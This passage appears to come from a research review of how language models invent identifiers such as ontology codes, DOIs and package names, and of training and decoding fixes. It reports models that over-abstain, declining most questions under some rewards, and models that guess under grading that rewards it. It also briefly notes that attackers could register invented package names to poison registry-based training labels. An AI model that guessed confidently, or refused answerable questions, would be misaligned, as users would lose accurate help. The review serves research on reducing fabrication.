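A pair counts as gained if the model got it wrong before fine-tuning and right afterward, and as lost in the opposite case. The last column gives the accuracy of GPT-4o, a much larger model, without extra training.

The Gene Ontology result looks like pure memorization. The model learned 77% of the trained terms but gained only 0.7% of the unseen ones. It also could no longer produce three quarters of the few unseen codes it had gotten right before.

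The model improved on unseen gene symbols, but the 13.9% figure overstates the gain because it leaves out the losses. The net gain is 7.9 percentage points from symbol to protein and 2.4 points from protein to symbol. The second figure is small partly because the model already got about 74% of the symbols right. It corrected 27% of the unseen symbols it had got wrong, compared with under 1% for Gene Ontology codes.

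The phenotype codes say little about generalization, because the model barely learned even the pairs it trained on.

### One gene with two identifiers

*From memorization to generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026), a revised version of the same study, used 600 training pairs per vocabulary and left out codes that never appear in the literature. The model now learned 20.7% of the trained phenotype codes, and its gain on trained Gene Ontology codes fell to 42.8%, so the amount a model memorizes evidently depends heavily on the setup. On unseen codes, the gains were still only 0.2% and 1.2%.

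The revised study also includes a better comparison, because the committee that names human genes gives each one both a symbol and a number. Tumor protein p53, for example, is both TP53 and HGNC:11998. When the model trained on symbols, it gained 24.7% and lost 3.7% of unseen pairs from symbol to gene name, and gained 8.2% and lost 4.3% in the other direction. When it trained on numbers, it gained 0.5% of unseen pairs in each direction. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave the right symbol for 98.7% of gene names and the right number for 8.5%.

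This comparison uses the same genes for both kinds of identifier but doesn't control for how often a model has seen each kind. On average, a symbol in the sample appears about 9,300 times in PubMed Central, while a number appears only once. The model learned 1.2% of the numbers it was trained on, so it had hardly any knowledge to extend to unseen ones.

An earlier study by members of the same team, *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs* (Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2024), has a similar problem. It found that GPT-4 gave the right gene symbol for 95% of protein names but the right accession number, an arbitrary database code, for only 46%. Accuracy on symbols was unrelated to how often they appeared, and the team attributes this to the symbols' meaningful form. But even the rarest groups of symbols averaged more than 100 mentions each, while the average accession number had 29. The study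 therefore could not show how well GPT-4 handles a symbol that is both regular and rare.

Something other than a naming pattern may explain the gain on unseen symbols. These pairs were absent from the fine-tuning data, but the pretraining data probably included many of them. Fine-tuning may have made stored pairs easier to recall, a possibility that Pericharla and colleagues also raise. It may also have taught the model the official wording of gene names, which would help most in going from symbol to name, where the gain was largest.

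There is some evidence that the model connects symbols with names. The team measured the similarity between the model's internal representations of names and identifiers, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. In the 2025 version, protein names had an average similarity of 0.54 with their own symbols and 0.48 with other symbols. For the arbitrary codes, there was no difference between a name's own code and other codes. The effect for symbols is modest, and part of it could come from letters shared by names and symbols.

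A stronger test would use invented genes, each with a symbol and a number that appear equally often in training. If the model did better on unseen symbols than on unseen numbers, neither frequency nor earlier memory could explain the difference. The test should also use newer models, because Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o date from 2024 and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a model from 2026.

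### When a wrong guess is a real record

A model that hasn't learned an arbitrary code can only guess it. Whether a wrong guess refers to something real depends partly on the density of the namespace, the share of possible strings that the registry has assigned.

PubMed numbers its records roughly in sequence, so nearly every number up to the latest belongs to a paper, and a wrong guess usually leads to a real but unrelated article. This would explain a case that Topaz and colleagues checked, in which the PubMed number given for a study of cardiovascular fat tissue belonged to an orthodontics paper. When the team accepted only PubMed numbers as proof that a reference was real, the share of verifiable answers fell from 30.9% to 18.0%. This drop doesn't measure how often PubMed numbers were wrong, because models could give a DOI instead.

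Phenotype codes are at the other extreme. Each has seven digits, which allows ten million codes, and the vocabulary has about 18,800 terms:

18,800 / 10,000,000 = 0.00188

If a model chose seven digits at random, it would produce a real code about once in 532 attempts, so more than 99.8% of its wrong answers would be codes that don't exist.

Real codes are spread unevenly over the ten million possible strings, however. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) reports that 34% of 18,988 phenotype codes begin with 000. That means about 6,460 of the 10,000 possible strings beginning with 000 are real codes. A model that has learned to start with 000 and chooses the other four digits at random would produce a real code about 65% of the time. Among strings that begin differently, only about one in 800 is a real code.

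GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B were also more accurate on codes that begin with 000, even after the team allowed for how often the codes are used. The team suggests that this comes from how the models split numbers into tokens. If a model reads HP:0001251 as the groups 000, 125 and 1, it can predict the first group easily and has to recall only the other two. Low numbers may also belong to older terms that are better known than the usage counts indicate. The effect did not appear for the Gene Ontology.

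Models also guess by reusing real codes they have learned. Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, asked four models for the codes of all 42,854 terms in the Gene Ontology. Only 0.43% of possible seven-digit strings are codes for these terms, so more than 99% of random guesses would be nonexistent codes. Yet only 7.6% of GPT-4's wrong answers were nonexistent codes. The rest were real codes for other terms.

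GPT-4 gave only 12,308 different codes for the 42,854 terms, so it must have repeated many. Pythia 12B, a smaller open model, gave just 1,353, and the ones it repeated most were often common on the web. When GPT-4 gave a wrong code, the term that code belonged to shared, on average, about a third of its words with the right term. These errors look more like mix-ups between related codes the models had memorized than like invented codes.

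The share of invented codes does not depend only on what fraction of possible codes are in use. Bombieri and colleagues also tested ICD-10, a classification of diseases, using codes with at most four digits. Shorter codes leave fewer unused strings, so a wrong guess should be more likely to match a real code. Yet 30% of GPT-4's errors on ICD-10 were invented codes, four times the share for the Gene Ontology.

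### Hospital codes with a check digit

Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, tested newer models on SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for hospital records. They gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 phrases from discharge summaries and asked for each phrase's code. Between 13.6% and 19.3% of the answers were codes that do not exist in the current US edition. When the team counted each distinct code once, the range was 34% to 53%, because the models gave most of the nonexistent codes only a few times each.

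The team works for a company that sells a rival system, and most of the answer key came from that system. This affects the accuracy scores, which ranged from 30% to 45%, but not the finding that a code does not exist.

The last digit of a SNOMED code is a check digit calculated from the other digits, so only one of the ten possible last digits is valid. In most tests, more than 99% of the malformed codes had the wrong check digit. An error in any earlier digit normally changes what the check digit should be, so the models' mistakes may not have been limited to the last digit.

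If models made up whole codes at random, about 10% would have a valid check digit, but only about 1 to 3% of the distinct nonexistent codes were well formed. A real code with a single wrong digit always fails the check, so many of the false codes may be real ones reproduced with small errors. Born and colleagues did not test this by measuring how close the false codes were to real ones.

Some answers were real codes from the wrong vocabulary. For MCV, a measurement of red blood cells, GPT-5.2 sometimes gave 787-2, which is a correct code for MCV in LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests. About 4% of the distinct codes were real SNOMED codes that the US edition no longer uses.

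The models were almost as likely to invent codes for common medical concepts as for rare ones (a correlation of −0.04). This doesn't rule out the view that rare facts are too weakly stored, because the team counted how often a concept comes up in discharge summaries, where doctors rarely write its code. For phenotype codes, Do and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy had a correlation of 0.33 with how often the code appears in PubMed Central, but only 0.03 with how often the term does. To recall an arbitrary code, a model needs to have seen the code itself, however familiar the concept is.

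### Which part of a DOI goes wrong

Many identifiers mix regular and arbitrary parts. A DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to an article, is a good example. The DOI of the 2026 fine-tuning study is:

`10.3389/fdgth.2026.1783907`

The first part belongs to the publisher, `fdgth` stands for the journal *Frontiers in Digital Health*, and 2026 is the year. A model that knows the publisher's pattern could produce these parts from the rest of the reference, but it could only recall or guess the final number.

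Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, compared the parts of 176 references that GPT-4o wrote for reviews of mental health research. Among the 141 references to real works, the error rates were:

| Part of the reference | Wrong |
|---|---|
| Author list | 14.9% |
| Journal | 15.2% |
| Title | 15.6% |
| Year | 23.4% |
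| Issue | 27.9% |
| Pages | 29.8% |
| Volume | 30.0% |
| DOI | 37.8% |

The numbers were wrong more often than the words, as expected if a model can partly reconstruct words from the topic. But the method exaggerates the difference, because the team counted a reference as real only if its title and authors closely matched an actual work. This excluded references with badly wrong titles or authors from the comparison.

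GPT-4o also supplied DOIs for 33 of the 35 fabricated references. Of these, 21 led to real but unrelated articles and 12 led nowhere. *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems* found a similar split for GPT-4, with 83 incorrect DOIs and 42 nonexistent ones. Publishers use only a tiny fraction of the strings that could be DOIs, so random strings would almost never lead to an article. The model must have combined a real publisher's pattern with a plausible number, or recalled the DOI of another paper. Linardon and colleagues did not distinguish between these possibilities.

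The difference matters for diagnosing errors. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) divides wrong details into fabricated ones, which have no real source, and substituted ones, which belong to another paper. It treats fabrication as a sign that the model generated the detail from noise, and substitution as a sign that it retrieved the wrong record. This reasoning works for titles, because an invented title almost never matches a real one. It is less reliable for numbers, because when a publisher numbers its articles in sequence, a random number in the right range will often belong to a real paper and look like a retrieval mistake.

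DOIs also break easily when researchers extract them from documents. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* classed 154 citations as having broken links and labeled them hallucinations. A second look showed that 116 of the DOIs had text from the following line or field attached, 33 were cut short, and only five had the form of a complete DOI. A missing or extra character makes an arbitrary identifier useless, whereas a reader can still recognize a slightly damaged title.

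Web addresses show a similar division. Most of the nonexistent addresses that Unit 42 collected combined a real domain with an invented path or subdomain. The false Books3 address from Nieman Lab's test may have redirected to another story because its invented article number already belonged to that story.

Package names are harder to divide into regular and freely chosen parts, because both usually consist of ordinary words. In `@dbml/sql-to-dbml`, only the prefix was real, while `huggingface-cli` consists entirely of sensible words. No published study seems to have counted which part of a package name models get wrong. Packages that share an owner's prefix would be a good place to start, because models have to recall or guess only the rest of the name.

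## What changes in training do

Researchers can test the explanations more directly by changing how a model is trained and counting its false names than by studying finished models. If weak storage is the main cause, a larger model or more exposure to real names should help. If models fabricate because training rewards guessing, rewarding abstention should reduce false names even if the model learns no new facts. A falling rate of false names can be misleading, however, because the rate also falls if the model stops naming packages altogether.

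### Larger and newer models

The lowest measured rate of nonexistent package names has not improved. It was 3.59% in the 2024 study, for GPT-4 Turbo, and 3.63% in Churilov's 2026 study, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Under the weak-storage view, the rate should have fallen, because the newer models' training text had more time to accumulate mentions of the packages that the shared prompts call for. The studies collected names differently, though, which could hide a modest improvement.

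Model size did not help within Anthropic's family either. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 4.09%. Churilov first attributed part of this to Haiku's use of extended thinking, but withdrew the explanation after finding that neither model had used it. The kind of prompt mattered more than the choice of model. Across all five models, the rate was 2 to 3% for Stack Overflow questions and about 5% for tasks a language model had written from package descriptions.

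The results for open models fit the storage view better. DeepSeek V3.2 is much larger than the open models of 2024 and no longer lags behind the closed models, although differences in its data and later training may explain part of the improvement. The open and closed trends could both be explained if extra capacity helps only until a model has stored the well-known packages. Many of the remaining errors may then come from requests that no real package satisfies, where remembering names better is not enough.

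### Training on real names

In their 2024 study, Spracklen and colleagues removed every false package name from the answers in their main experiment and fine-tuned two small models on the remaining 560,000 samples. The share of false names fell from 16.14% to 2.66% for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, lower than for any OpenAI model in the study, and from 26.28% to 10.27% for CodeLlama 7B.

The models also became worse at programming. On HumanEval, a set of short problems where the model's program has to pass tests, DeepSeek's score fell from 51.4% to 25.3% and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. This may be because the training samples paired a task or a piece of code with a list of packages, so the models practiced writing lists instead of programs.

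The weak-storage view predicts the fall in fabrication, since the training repeated real names many times. But a model could instead have memorized which names to give for particular prompts. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, tested this on a smaller scale. They fine-tuned three small models on 50 prompts each and then tried several hundred new ones. They kept only prompts that had produced a false name in more than half of a model's answers, so the starting rates are high. DeepSeek Coder's fabrication rate fell from 40.9% to 1.9% on the prompts it had trained on, but only from 44.1% to 21.4% on new ones.

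The same experiment shows that a fabrication rate can improve because a model names few packages at all. When the team asked the fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 for install commands, neither gave any false packages, but they also gave almost no real ones.

### Training against false names

Liu and colleagues' method, BOUND, also trains on the false names. It finds the five parts of the network that most affect the choice between real and false names, then adjusts a small number of added parameters there. The training aims to make the real names in the model's earlier answers more likely and the false ones less likely, while keeping its other predictions close to those of the original model.

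The method worked best on the kind of request it had trained on. These are the average shares of false names for the three models, on prompts that were not part of the training:

| Request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend packages | 44.2% | 15.3% |
| Write install commands | 33.4% | 22.0% |
| Write code | 26.2% | 22.8% |

Scores on HumanEval changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. If the training had mainly strengthened the models' memory of real packages, the benefit should have carried over more fully to code. Much of what the models learned seems to be how to answer direct requests for packages. Liu and colleagues suggest another reason: false names enter code through module imports, where the method acts less directly.

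The team also removed each training goal in turn. Without the goal of making false names less likely, the share of false names was 56.5%, compared with 15.1% for the full method on the same prompts. This suggests that practice with real names does not by itself teach a model to reject false ones. But removing the goal of preserving other predictions was almost as harmful, so part of the effect may come from unstable training.

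Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, use the registry itself as the source of labels. In their method, adaptive unlearning, the model writes code for a prompt and then lists the packages that the code requires and others that would be useful. A program looks up each name in a saved copy of the PyPI list and sorts the tokens of the answer into real names, false names and everything else. Training then minimizes a weighted sum:

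total loss = 1.00 × (loss on real names) + 1.25 × (loss on false names) + 1.00 × (loss on other tokens)

The loss on real names is the ordinary one from pretraining, which falls as the model gives those names a higher probability. For a false name, the loss is equivalent to

log(1 + (p / p₀)^β)

where p is the probability the model now gives the name, p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β controls the strength of the effect. When training begins, p equals p₀ and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It approaches zero as the name becomes unlikely, and the pressure on the model fades with it. Simpler methods keep pushing after the name has gone, which can damage the model's other abilities.

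The model trains on each batch of answers several times before it writes new ones. Once a prompt stops producing false names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and continues with the new version. Both steps mattered, since the rate of false names stayed at 13.8% when the model saw each batch only once and at 10.7% without rewording.

With the full method, the rate fell from 21.23% to 2.56% for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and from 27.75% to 6.13% for one with 16 billion. The smaller model's average score on four coding tests rose slightly, from 67.0% to 68.6%, while the larger one's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. Any loss in coding performance was much smaller than in the 2024 experiment.

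However, training started from 20 prompts, and the 40 test prompts were rewordings of those 20. The results show that the models learned better names for these tasks across different phrasings, but they don't show how the models would do on a new task. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the gain would be smaller on new tasks.

One of the 20 tasks was to write a web framework that supports two Python standards, WSGI and ASGI. The model first recommended nonexistent packages called `wsgi` and `asgi`, names that repeat words from the prompt. During training, the probability of these names fell toward zero, while the probability of `uvicorn` and `wsgiref` rose from almost nothing to near certainty. Both new names are real, but `wsgiref` comes with Python and doesn't need to be installed. Checking a name against a registry can show that it exists, but not that it suits the task.

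This result is hard to explain on a strict version of the weak-storage view. The method reinforces only real names that the model has already produced, so it adds no package names from outside. In these cases the model had evidently stored usable names but was more likely to produce false ones. In the larger model, suppressing false names alone reduced the rate to 7.1%, while reinforcing real names alone reduced it only to 24.1%. In the smaller model, either half of the method alone reduced it to about 12%.

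The paper's title calls the method "surgical", which is only partly true. The team measured how far each model's output probabilities had moved from the original, on a scale where zero means no change. For the smaller model, the figure was 1.42 for questions about packages and only 0.08 for code, but it was 0.99 for general instructions, a change that the coding scores would not reveal.

Spracklen and colleagues point out that labels from a registry also have a security weakness. If an attacker registers a false name before the developer copies the registry's list, the program labels it as real and training makes the model recommend it more often. Nothing in the process would reveal the mistake, so they advise using a copy audited for such names.

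Registration of these false names seems to be rare so far. Churilov found that only about 1% of them gained a registered package within six months. Churilov had also accidentally left public, for those six months, a list of names that all five models invent. Registrations did not detectably increase, but the study could have detected only a large increase, from 1% to about 10%. Attackers would have a stronger reason to register such names if they knew that developers were training models on the registry.

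### Training on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning is a risky way to teach models more real names, even if they fabricate names because they have stored too few real ones. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on short factual questions and varied how many of the answers it could already produce. They classed an answer as unknown if the model never gave it in 170 attempts.

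The model learned the unknown answers slowly, and as it did so, it got more questions wrong in a separate test. A simple formula described its accuracy, in percent, well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

K is the share of training examples that were known and that the model had learned to answer, and U is the share that were unknown and that it had learned to answer. Suppose half of the examples are unknown. Once the model has learned only the known half, its accuracy is 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%. Once it has also learned the unknown half, its accuracy falls to 36.4%. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm because the model had learned few of the unknown answers by then.

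The damage extended to kinds of questions outside the training. For example, learning unfamiliar answers about where places are could lead to errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was probably learning a habit of giving answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support, which fits the view that models are trained to guess.

In the fine-tuning examples, Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers the model didn't know with "I don't know". Before the change, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. Afterward, it answered 58.7% of them and got 61.8% of those right. Over the whole test, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and correct ones from 43% to about 36%. The researchers say the developers of Llama 3 applied the finding by matching their fine-tuning examples to what the model already knew.

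Later studies cited in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) found the effect with long answers and general instruction data, so the problem is not limited to short questions. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), fine-tuning a model on new individuals quickly damaged its recall of facts about the old ones. Mixing the old facts back into the training data only partly prevented this.

A later paper, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), disputes the idea that models learn a habit of guessing. The researchers taught small models that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as `Loc_fcfb46ee`. Both kinds should do equal harm if unfamiliar facts merely taught a model to guess, or if the model were running out of space to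 store facts.

After models were trained on a million new facts, their accuracy on real places they had known fell by 39 percentage points when the facts used invented names, but by no more than 4 when they used codes. A smaller test with 10,000 facts also included names in which codes replaced one or two of the pieces. The loss was greater the more closely the new names resembled real ones, rising from 2.1 points for pure codes to 10.3 for full invented names.

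The explanation is close to Smith and colleagues' account of overlapping concepts. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the update also pushes similar stored places, such as Milan, toward Greece. In Kaplan and colleagues' model of this process, a stored fact becomes more likely to be lost as the following ratio falls:

m / (η √(S / d))

Here m is the correct answer's lead over its closest rival, η is the size of each training step, S is the total overlap between the new names and the stored one, and d is the number of dimensions. Strongly stored facts and facts in larger networks are therefore safer.

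The experiment does not rule out a habit of guessing, because it counted an error only if the model had previously known the answer. It would miss any increase in invented answers about things the model never knew, and many false package names and references are probably of this kind.

If package names behave like place names, teaching a model thousands of new ones could corrupt its memory of similar real ones, while teaching it database codes would do less harm. Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2 by penalizing the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself, and the model still learned the new facts. Training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, also protected the old facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones.

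Developers could also attach an identifier to each training document and train the model to give that identifier when it states something from the document. On the weak-storage view, this should help because the model would see the identifier beside the content more often. It could help only with documents in the training text, since fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on some arbitrary codes did not teach it the codes left out of that training. The low interference from random codes is encouraging, but the models tested were given a code and answered with a country. To cite a source, a model has to write the code, which gives it many more chances to make a mistake.

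### Rewarding abstention

If the argument about grading is right, a model should fabricate less when training stops treating "I don't know" as a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training the same models under two rewards. Both gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The two-way reward also gave −1 for abstaining, while the three-way reward gave 0.

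For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a group has three wrong answers and one abstention. The two-way reward gives all four −1, so the model learns nothing from them. The three-way reward gives the wrong answers −1 and the abstention 0, so the average is −0.75 and the abstention becomes more likely.

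The table gives average results on four sets of factual questions, which the models answered without searching. The last column is the remainder.

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
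| Qwen2.5 7B, two-way reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

This is strong evidence that grading affects how often models give wrong answers, because the two rewards differed only in how they scored abstaining. Models that started with the same stored facts gave three to five times as many wrong answers under the two-way reward as under the three-way one. The difference remained when the models had retrieved documents to read. Llama then gave 47.7% wrong answers under the two-way reward and 18.8% under the three-way one.

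The three-way reward reduced the share of correct answers by 5.7 percentage points for Llama and 10 for Qwen, compared with the two-way reward. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the three-way reward to the same two models, using questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Qwen then abstained on 83.0% of the test questions, and its share of correct answers fell by about half, from 23.0% to 11.9%.

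They trace this to the early stages of training, when many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Training on these groups makes the model more likely to abstain, and it can end up declining every question. All answers in a group then score the same, so training can't teach it to start answering again.

Their own reward depends on whether the model can answer the question at all:

| Answers in the group | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
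|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is correct | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| None is correct | – | −1 | +1 |

For part of the data, the first stage of training gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so that the model doesn't give up too early. With this method, Llama answered 42.7% of the Natural Questions test correctly and 16.7% wrongly, compared with 38.7% and 55.3% before training. Gao and colleagues describe this as reducing false answers without losing accuracy. That is true compared with the untrained model, but training for correct answers alone reached 56.3%, so caution still lowered accuracy considerably.

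That last figure also complicates the argument about grading. Rewarding only correct answers eliminated abstention, as expected, but it also reduced Llama's wrong answers on this test from 55.3% to 43.7%, apparently because the model got better at recalling what it had stored. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the reward that ignored abstention slightly increased wrong answers on the same test. Training for accuracy can therefore both encourage guessing and improve recall, and which effect is larger depends on the setup.

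Other researchers have adjusted the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward can reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varies the reward according to how well a model's answers to the same question agree. This did better than the fixed three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets.

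A reward can instead depend on the confidence the model reports with its answer. Under the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, a model that reports a confidence of c loses (1 − c)² points if its answer is right and c² if it is wrong. If 30% of its answers are right, it loses an average of 0.57 points by reporting 0.9 and 0.21 by reporting 0.3, the lowest possible average loss. The model scores best when its reported confidence matches its accuracy, and the user can then decide how much risk to accept. But an install command has no place for a confidence level, so a coding assistant would have to give a warning or decline to answer when its confidence is low.

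These reward experiments used general questions or mathematics, not package names, links or references. A package registry would make package names easy to score, with +1 for a real name, 0 for no name and −1 for a nonexistent one. But a model could then get the full reward by recommending `numpy` for every task, so the reward would also need to test whether the package does what the user asked.

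## What changes in decoding and lookup do

Developers can also reduce false names without retraining a model, either by changing how the program picks each token or by checking names against a record of real ones. Neither method adds anything to the model's memory, so the results also give some evidence about where false names come from.

### Lowering the temperature

A low temperature would remove most false names only if they came from unlucky draws. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% at a temperature of 1. The first token's probability rises to 99% at a temperature of 0.1 and falls to 44% at 1.5. At a low temperature, the program is therefore almost certain to choose the likeliest token, whether it leads to a real name or a false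 one.

Unit 42 designed prompts to provoke invented addresses and ran them at three temperatures. The share of nonexistent addresses was 34.6% at 0.1, 32.5% at 0.7 and 43.1% at 1.5. Random sampling can explain the increase at 1.5, but hardly any of the false addresses at 0.1. Spracklen and colleagues found that higher temperatures also produced more false package names, but low temperatures did not eliminate them.

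A false name that still appears at a low temperature is usually the model's most probable answer. Unit 42 considers such names the most useful to attackers because the model is likely to give them to many users.

Choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable complete name. Suppose a real name begins with a token that has a 40% probability, and the rest of the name is then certain. Another token has a 60% probability but leads to ten false names, each with an overall probability of 6%. At a very low temperature, the program picks the second token and writes a false name, even though the real one is the most probable single answer. Sampling many answers at a temperature of 1 and keeping the most common one would recover the real name in this case.

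### Allowing only registered names

Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing a name that is not on a list of valid names. A program arranges these names as a tree, in which names that start with the same tokens share a branch. As the model writes, the program detects where a name begins, such as just after `pip install`. From there, it sets the probability of every token that would leave the tree to zero and scales up the others. The model can end the name only where a complete valid name ends, and the program then lifts the constraint.

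Consider a toy registry with four packages: `pdf`, `pdf-merge`, `pdf-split` and `image-merge`. A user asks for a package that rotates PDF pages, which none of them does. With invented probabilities, the steps might be:

| Written so far | Model's probabilities | Tokens in the tree | Probabilities after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | `pdf` 60%, `py` 30%, `image` 10% | `pdf`, `image` | `pdf` 86%, `image` 14% |
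| `pdf` | `-` 70%, `tools` 20%, end of name 10% | `-`, end of name | `-` 87.5%, end of name 12.5% |
| `pdf-` | `rotate` 90%, `split` 6%, `merge` 2%, others 2% | `split`, `merge` | `split` 75%, `merge` 25% |

The likeliest result is `pdf-split`, which exists but doesn't rotate pages.

Masking can also change which of two real names is more likely. Without masking, the model would write `pdf` 6% of the time (0.6 × 0.1) and `pdf-split` 2.5% of the time (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.06). With masking, it writes `pdf` about 11% of the time and `pdf-split` about 56%. The hyphen had a high probability only because it led toward the false name, and the program blocks that name only after the model has written the hyphen. Comparing the probabilities of complete names would avoid this, but it takes more computation.

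Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that developed BOUND, applied constrained decoding to PyPI in *PackMonitor*. Their program constrains only the names that follow `pip install` in a block of code. It stores 706,618 package names character by character and works out which of the model's tokens fit the next permitted characters. Building this structure takes about four seconds, so the program builds it once and reloads it in less than a tenth of a second.

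The team tested five open models from 2023 and 2024, each with about seven or eight billion parameters. Another model wrote 1,000 requests for each of them to provoke false names. Between 3.3% and 8.4% of the package names were false without the constraint, and none were false with it. Responses took 7 to 28% longer with the constraint. The paper's text puts the added time at no more than 0.3 seconds, but its measurements show almost 0.6 seconds for CodeLlama.

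The rate of zero follows from the design, since a name taken from PyPI's list will pass a check against PyPI. Scores on the HumanEval programming problems did not change, but those problems ask for program code, not install commands, so the constraint was unlikely to affect the scores. Liu and colleagues also report that the models named about as many packages as before, which is true of four models, which named 2 to 11% fewer, but not of CodeLlama, which named 1,514 instead of 1,004. They don't explain this increase, and they did not test whether the packages suited the requests.

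That missing test would also help separate the explanations for false names. If a model often names the right package once the false one is unavailable, it had stored the right name but ranked the false one higher. If it names an irrelevant package, it may never have learned the right name, or there may be no right package.

### What the guarantee covers

The method guarantees only that a name is on the list. The package may be wrong for the task, incompatible with the user's other software, or malicious, since an attacker can get a false name onto PyPI's list by registering it. An outdated list also blocks new packages and allows deleted ones. A company could list only packages it has approved, which would be safer but would exclude many useful ones.

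Forcing the model to write a real name can also hide a mistake. If the model invents a package name that nobody has registered, the install command fails and the user notices, whereas a real but unsuitable package installs normally. Developers could add an entry to the tree that means "no suitable package", but the model would still have to choose it over a plausible name.

Liu and colleagues' program covers install commands in chat answers, but not names in the configuration files where many projects list their packages, or the work of coding agents. It also requires control over the model's token probabilities, so people who use a closed model through its developer's service generally cannot add it.

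Constrained decoding would help less with database codes, even though complete lists of them exist. Most of the wrong Gene Ontology codes that GPT-4 gave Bombieri and colleagues were real codes for other terms, so the constraint would have allowed them. For web addresses, there is no complete list to constrain decoding with.

### Looking up package names

Retrieval and self-checking are less strict. In retrieval, a program searches for real packages related to the request and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. In self-checking, the model reviews its answer and rewrites it if it finds a false name. Spracklen and colleagues found that retrieval lowered DeepSeek Coder's rate of false names from 16.14% to 12.24%. Self-checking lowered CodeLlama's rate only from 26.28% to 25.51%.

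Liu and colleagues tried both methods on their five models. This is the share of package names that were false:

| Model | Neither | Retrieval | Self-checking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 8.39% | 5.77% | 7.55% | 6.17% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.27% | 5.94% | 3.98% | 1.30% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 3.25% | 3.33% | 1.95% | 2.54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.93% | 4.79% | 3.93% | 4.34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71% | 5.15% | 4.22% | 4.76% |

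CodeLlama's rate fell to 1.30% with both methods, but it also named far fewer packages, 231 instead of 1,004. Qwen's slight increase with retrieval, from 18 false names to 20, could easily be chance. Differences this small don't need an explanation, though Liu and colleagues suggest that the added information made some models overconfident.

Retrieval has a limited effect because it gives the model some real names but doesn't prevent it from writing false ones. Self-checking relies on the same memory that produced the false names, but it still lowered the rate of false names by 10 to 40% for all five models. This suggests that models can recognize that some of the names they write are false.

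Checking each name against the registry doesn't depend on the model's memory. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a program that does this and asks for a new answer if it finds a problem. They tested it on 300 Python requests, about a third of them designed to elicit false names. Llama 3.1 8B gave acceptable answers to 186 on the first attempt. A second attempt at a higher temperature succeeded on 28 of the other 114. The larger Llama 3.3 70B then tried 85 of the remaining 86 and succeeded on 14. In total, 76% of the requests ended with an acceptable answer.

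Raj and Sahu attribute the larger model's poor results to its being from the same family as the smaller one, because the two often invented the same names. But they did not test a model from another family. Such a model might also have done poorly, because the 85 requests were the ones the smaller model had failed twice.

Checking only whether a package exists misses false names that someone has registered, so the program also checks each registered package for warning signs, mainly whether PyPI lists any maintainers and whether there is a link to GitHub. About half of the 179 names it flagged were registered, and Raj and Sahu describe the registered ones as squatted names or low-quality imitations of well-known packages.

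This description is probably too strong, because they did not inspect every package. At least 52 of the 90 or so flags on registered names involve five names, including `pil`, `faiss` and `skimage`. Correct programs import modules with these names, but the packages that provide the modules have different names. The checker reads import statements as well as install commands. It has a list of such mismatches but consults it only when PyPI has no package under the module's name, so it may have flagged correct code. Still, a user who installs a package under the module's name may get the wrong one.

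### Checking links

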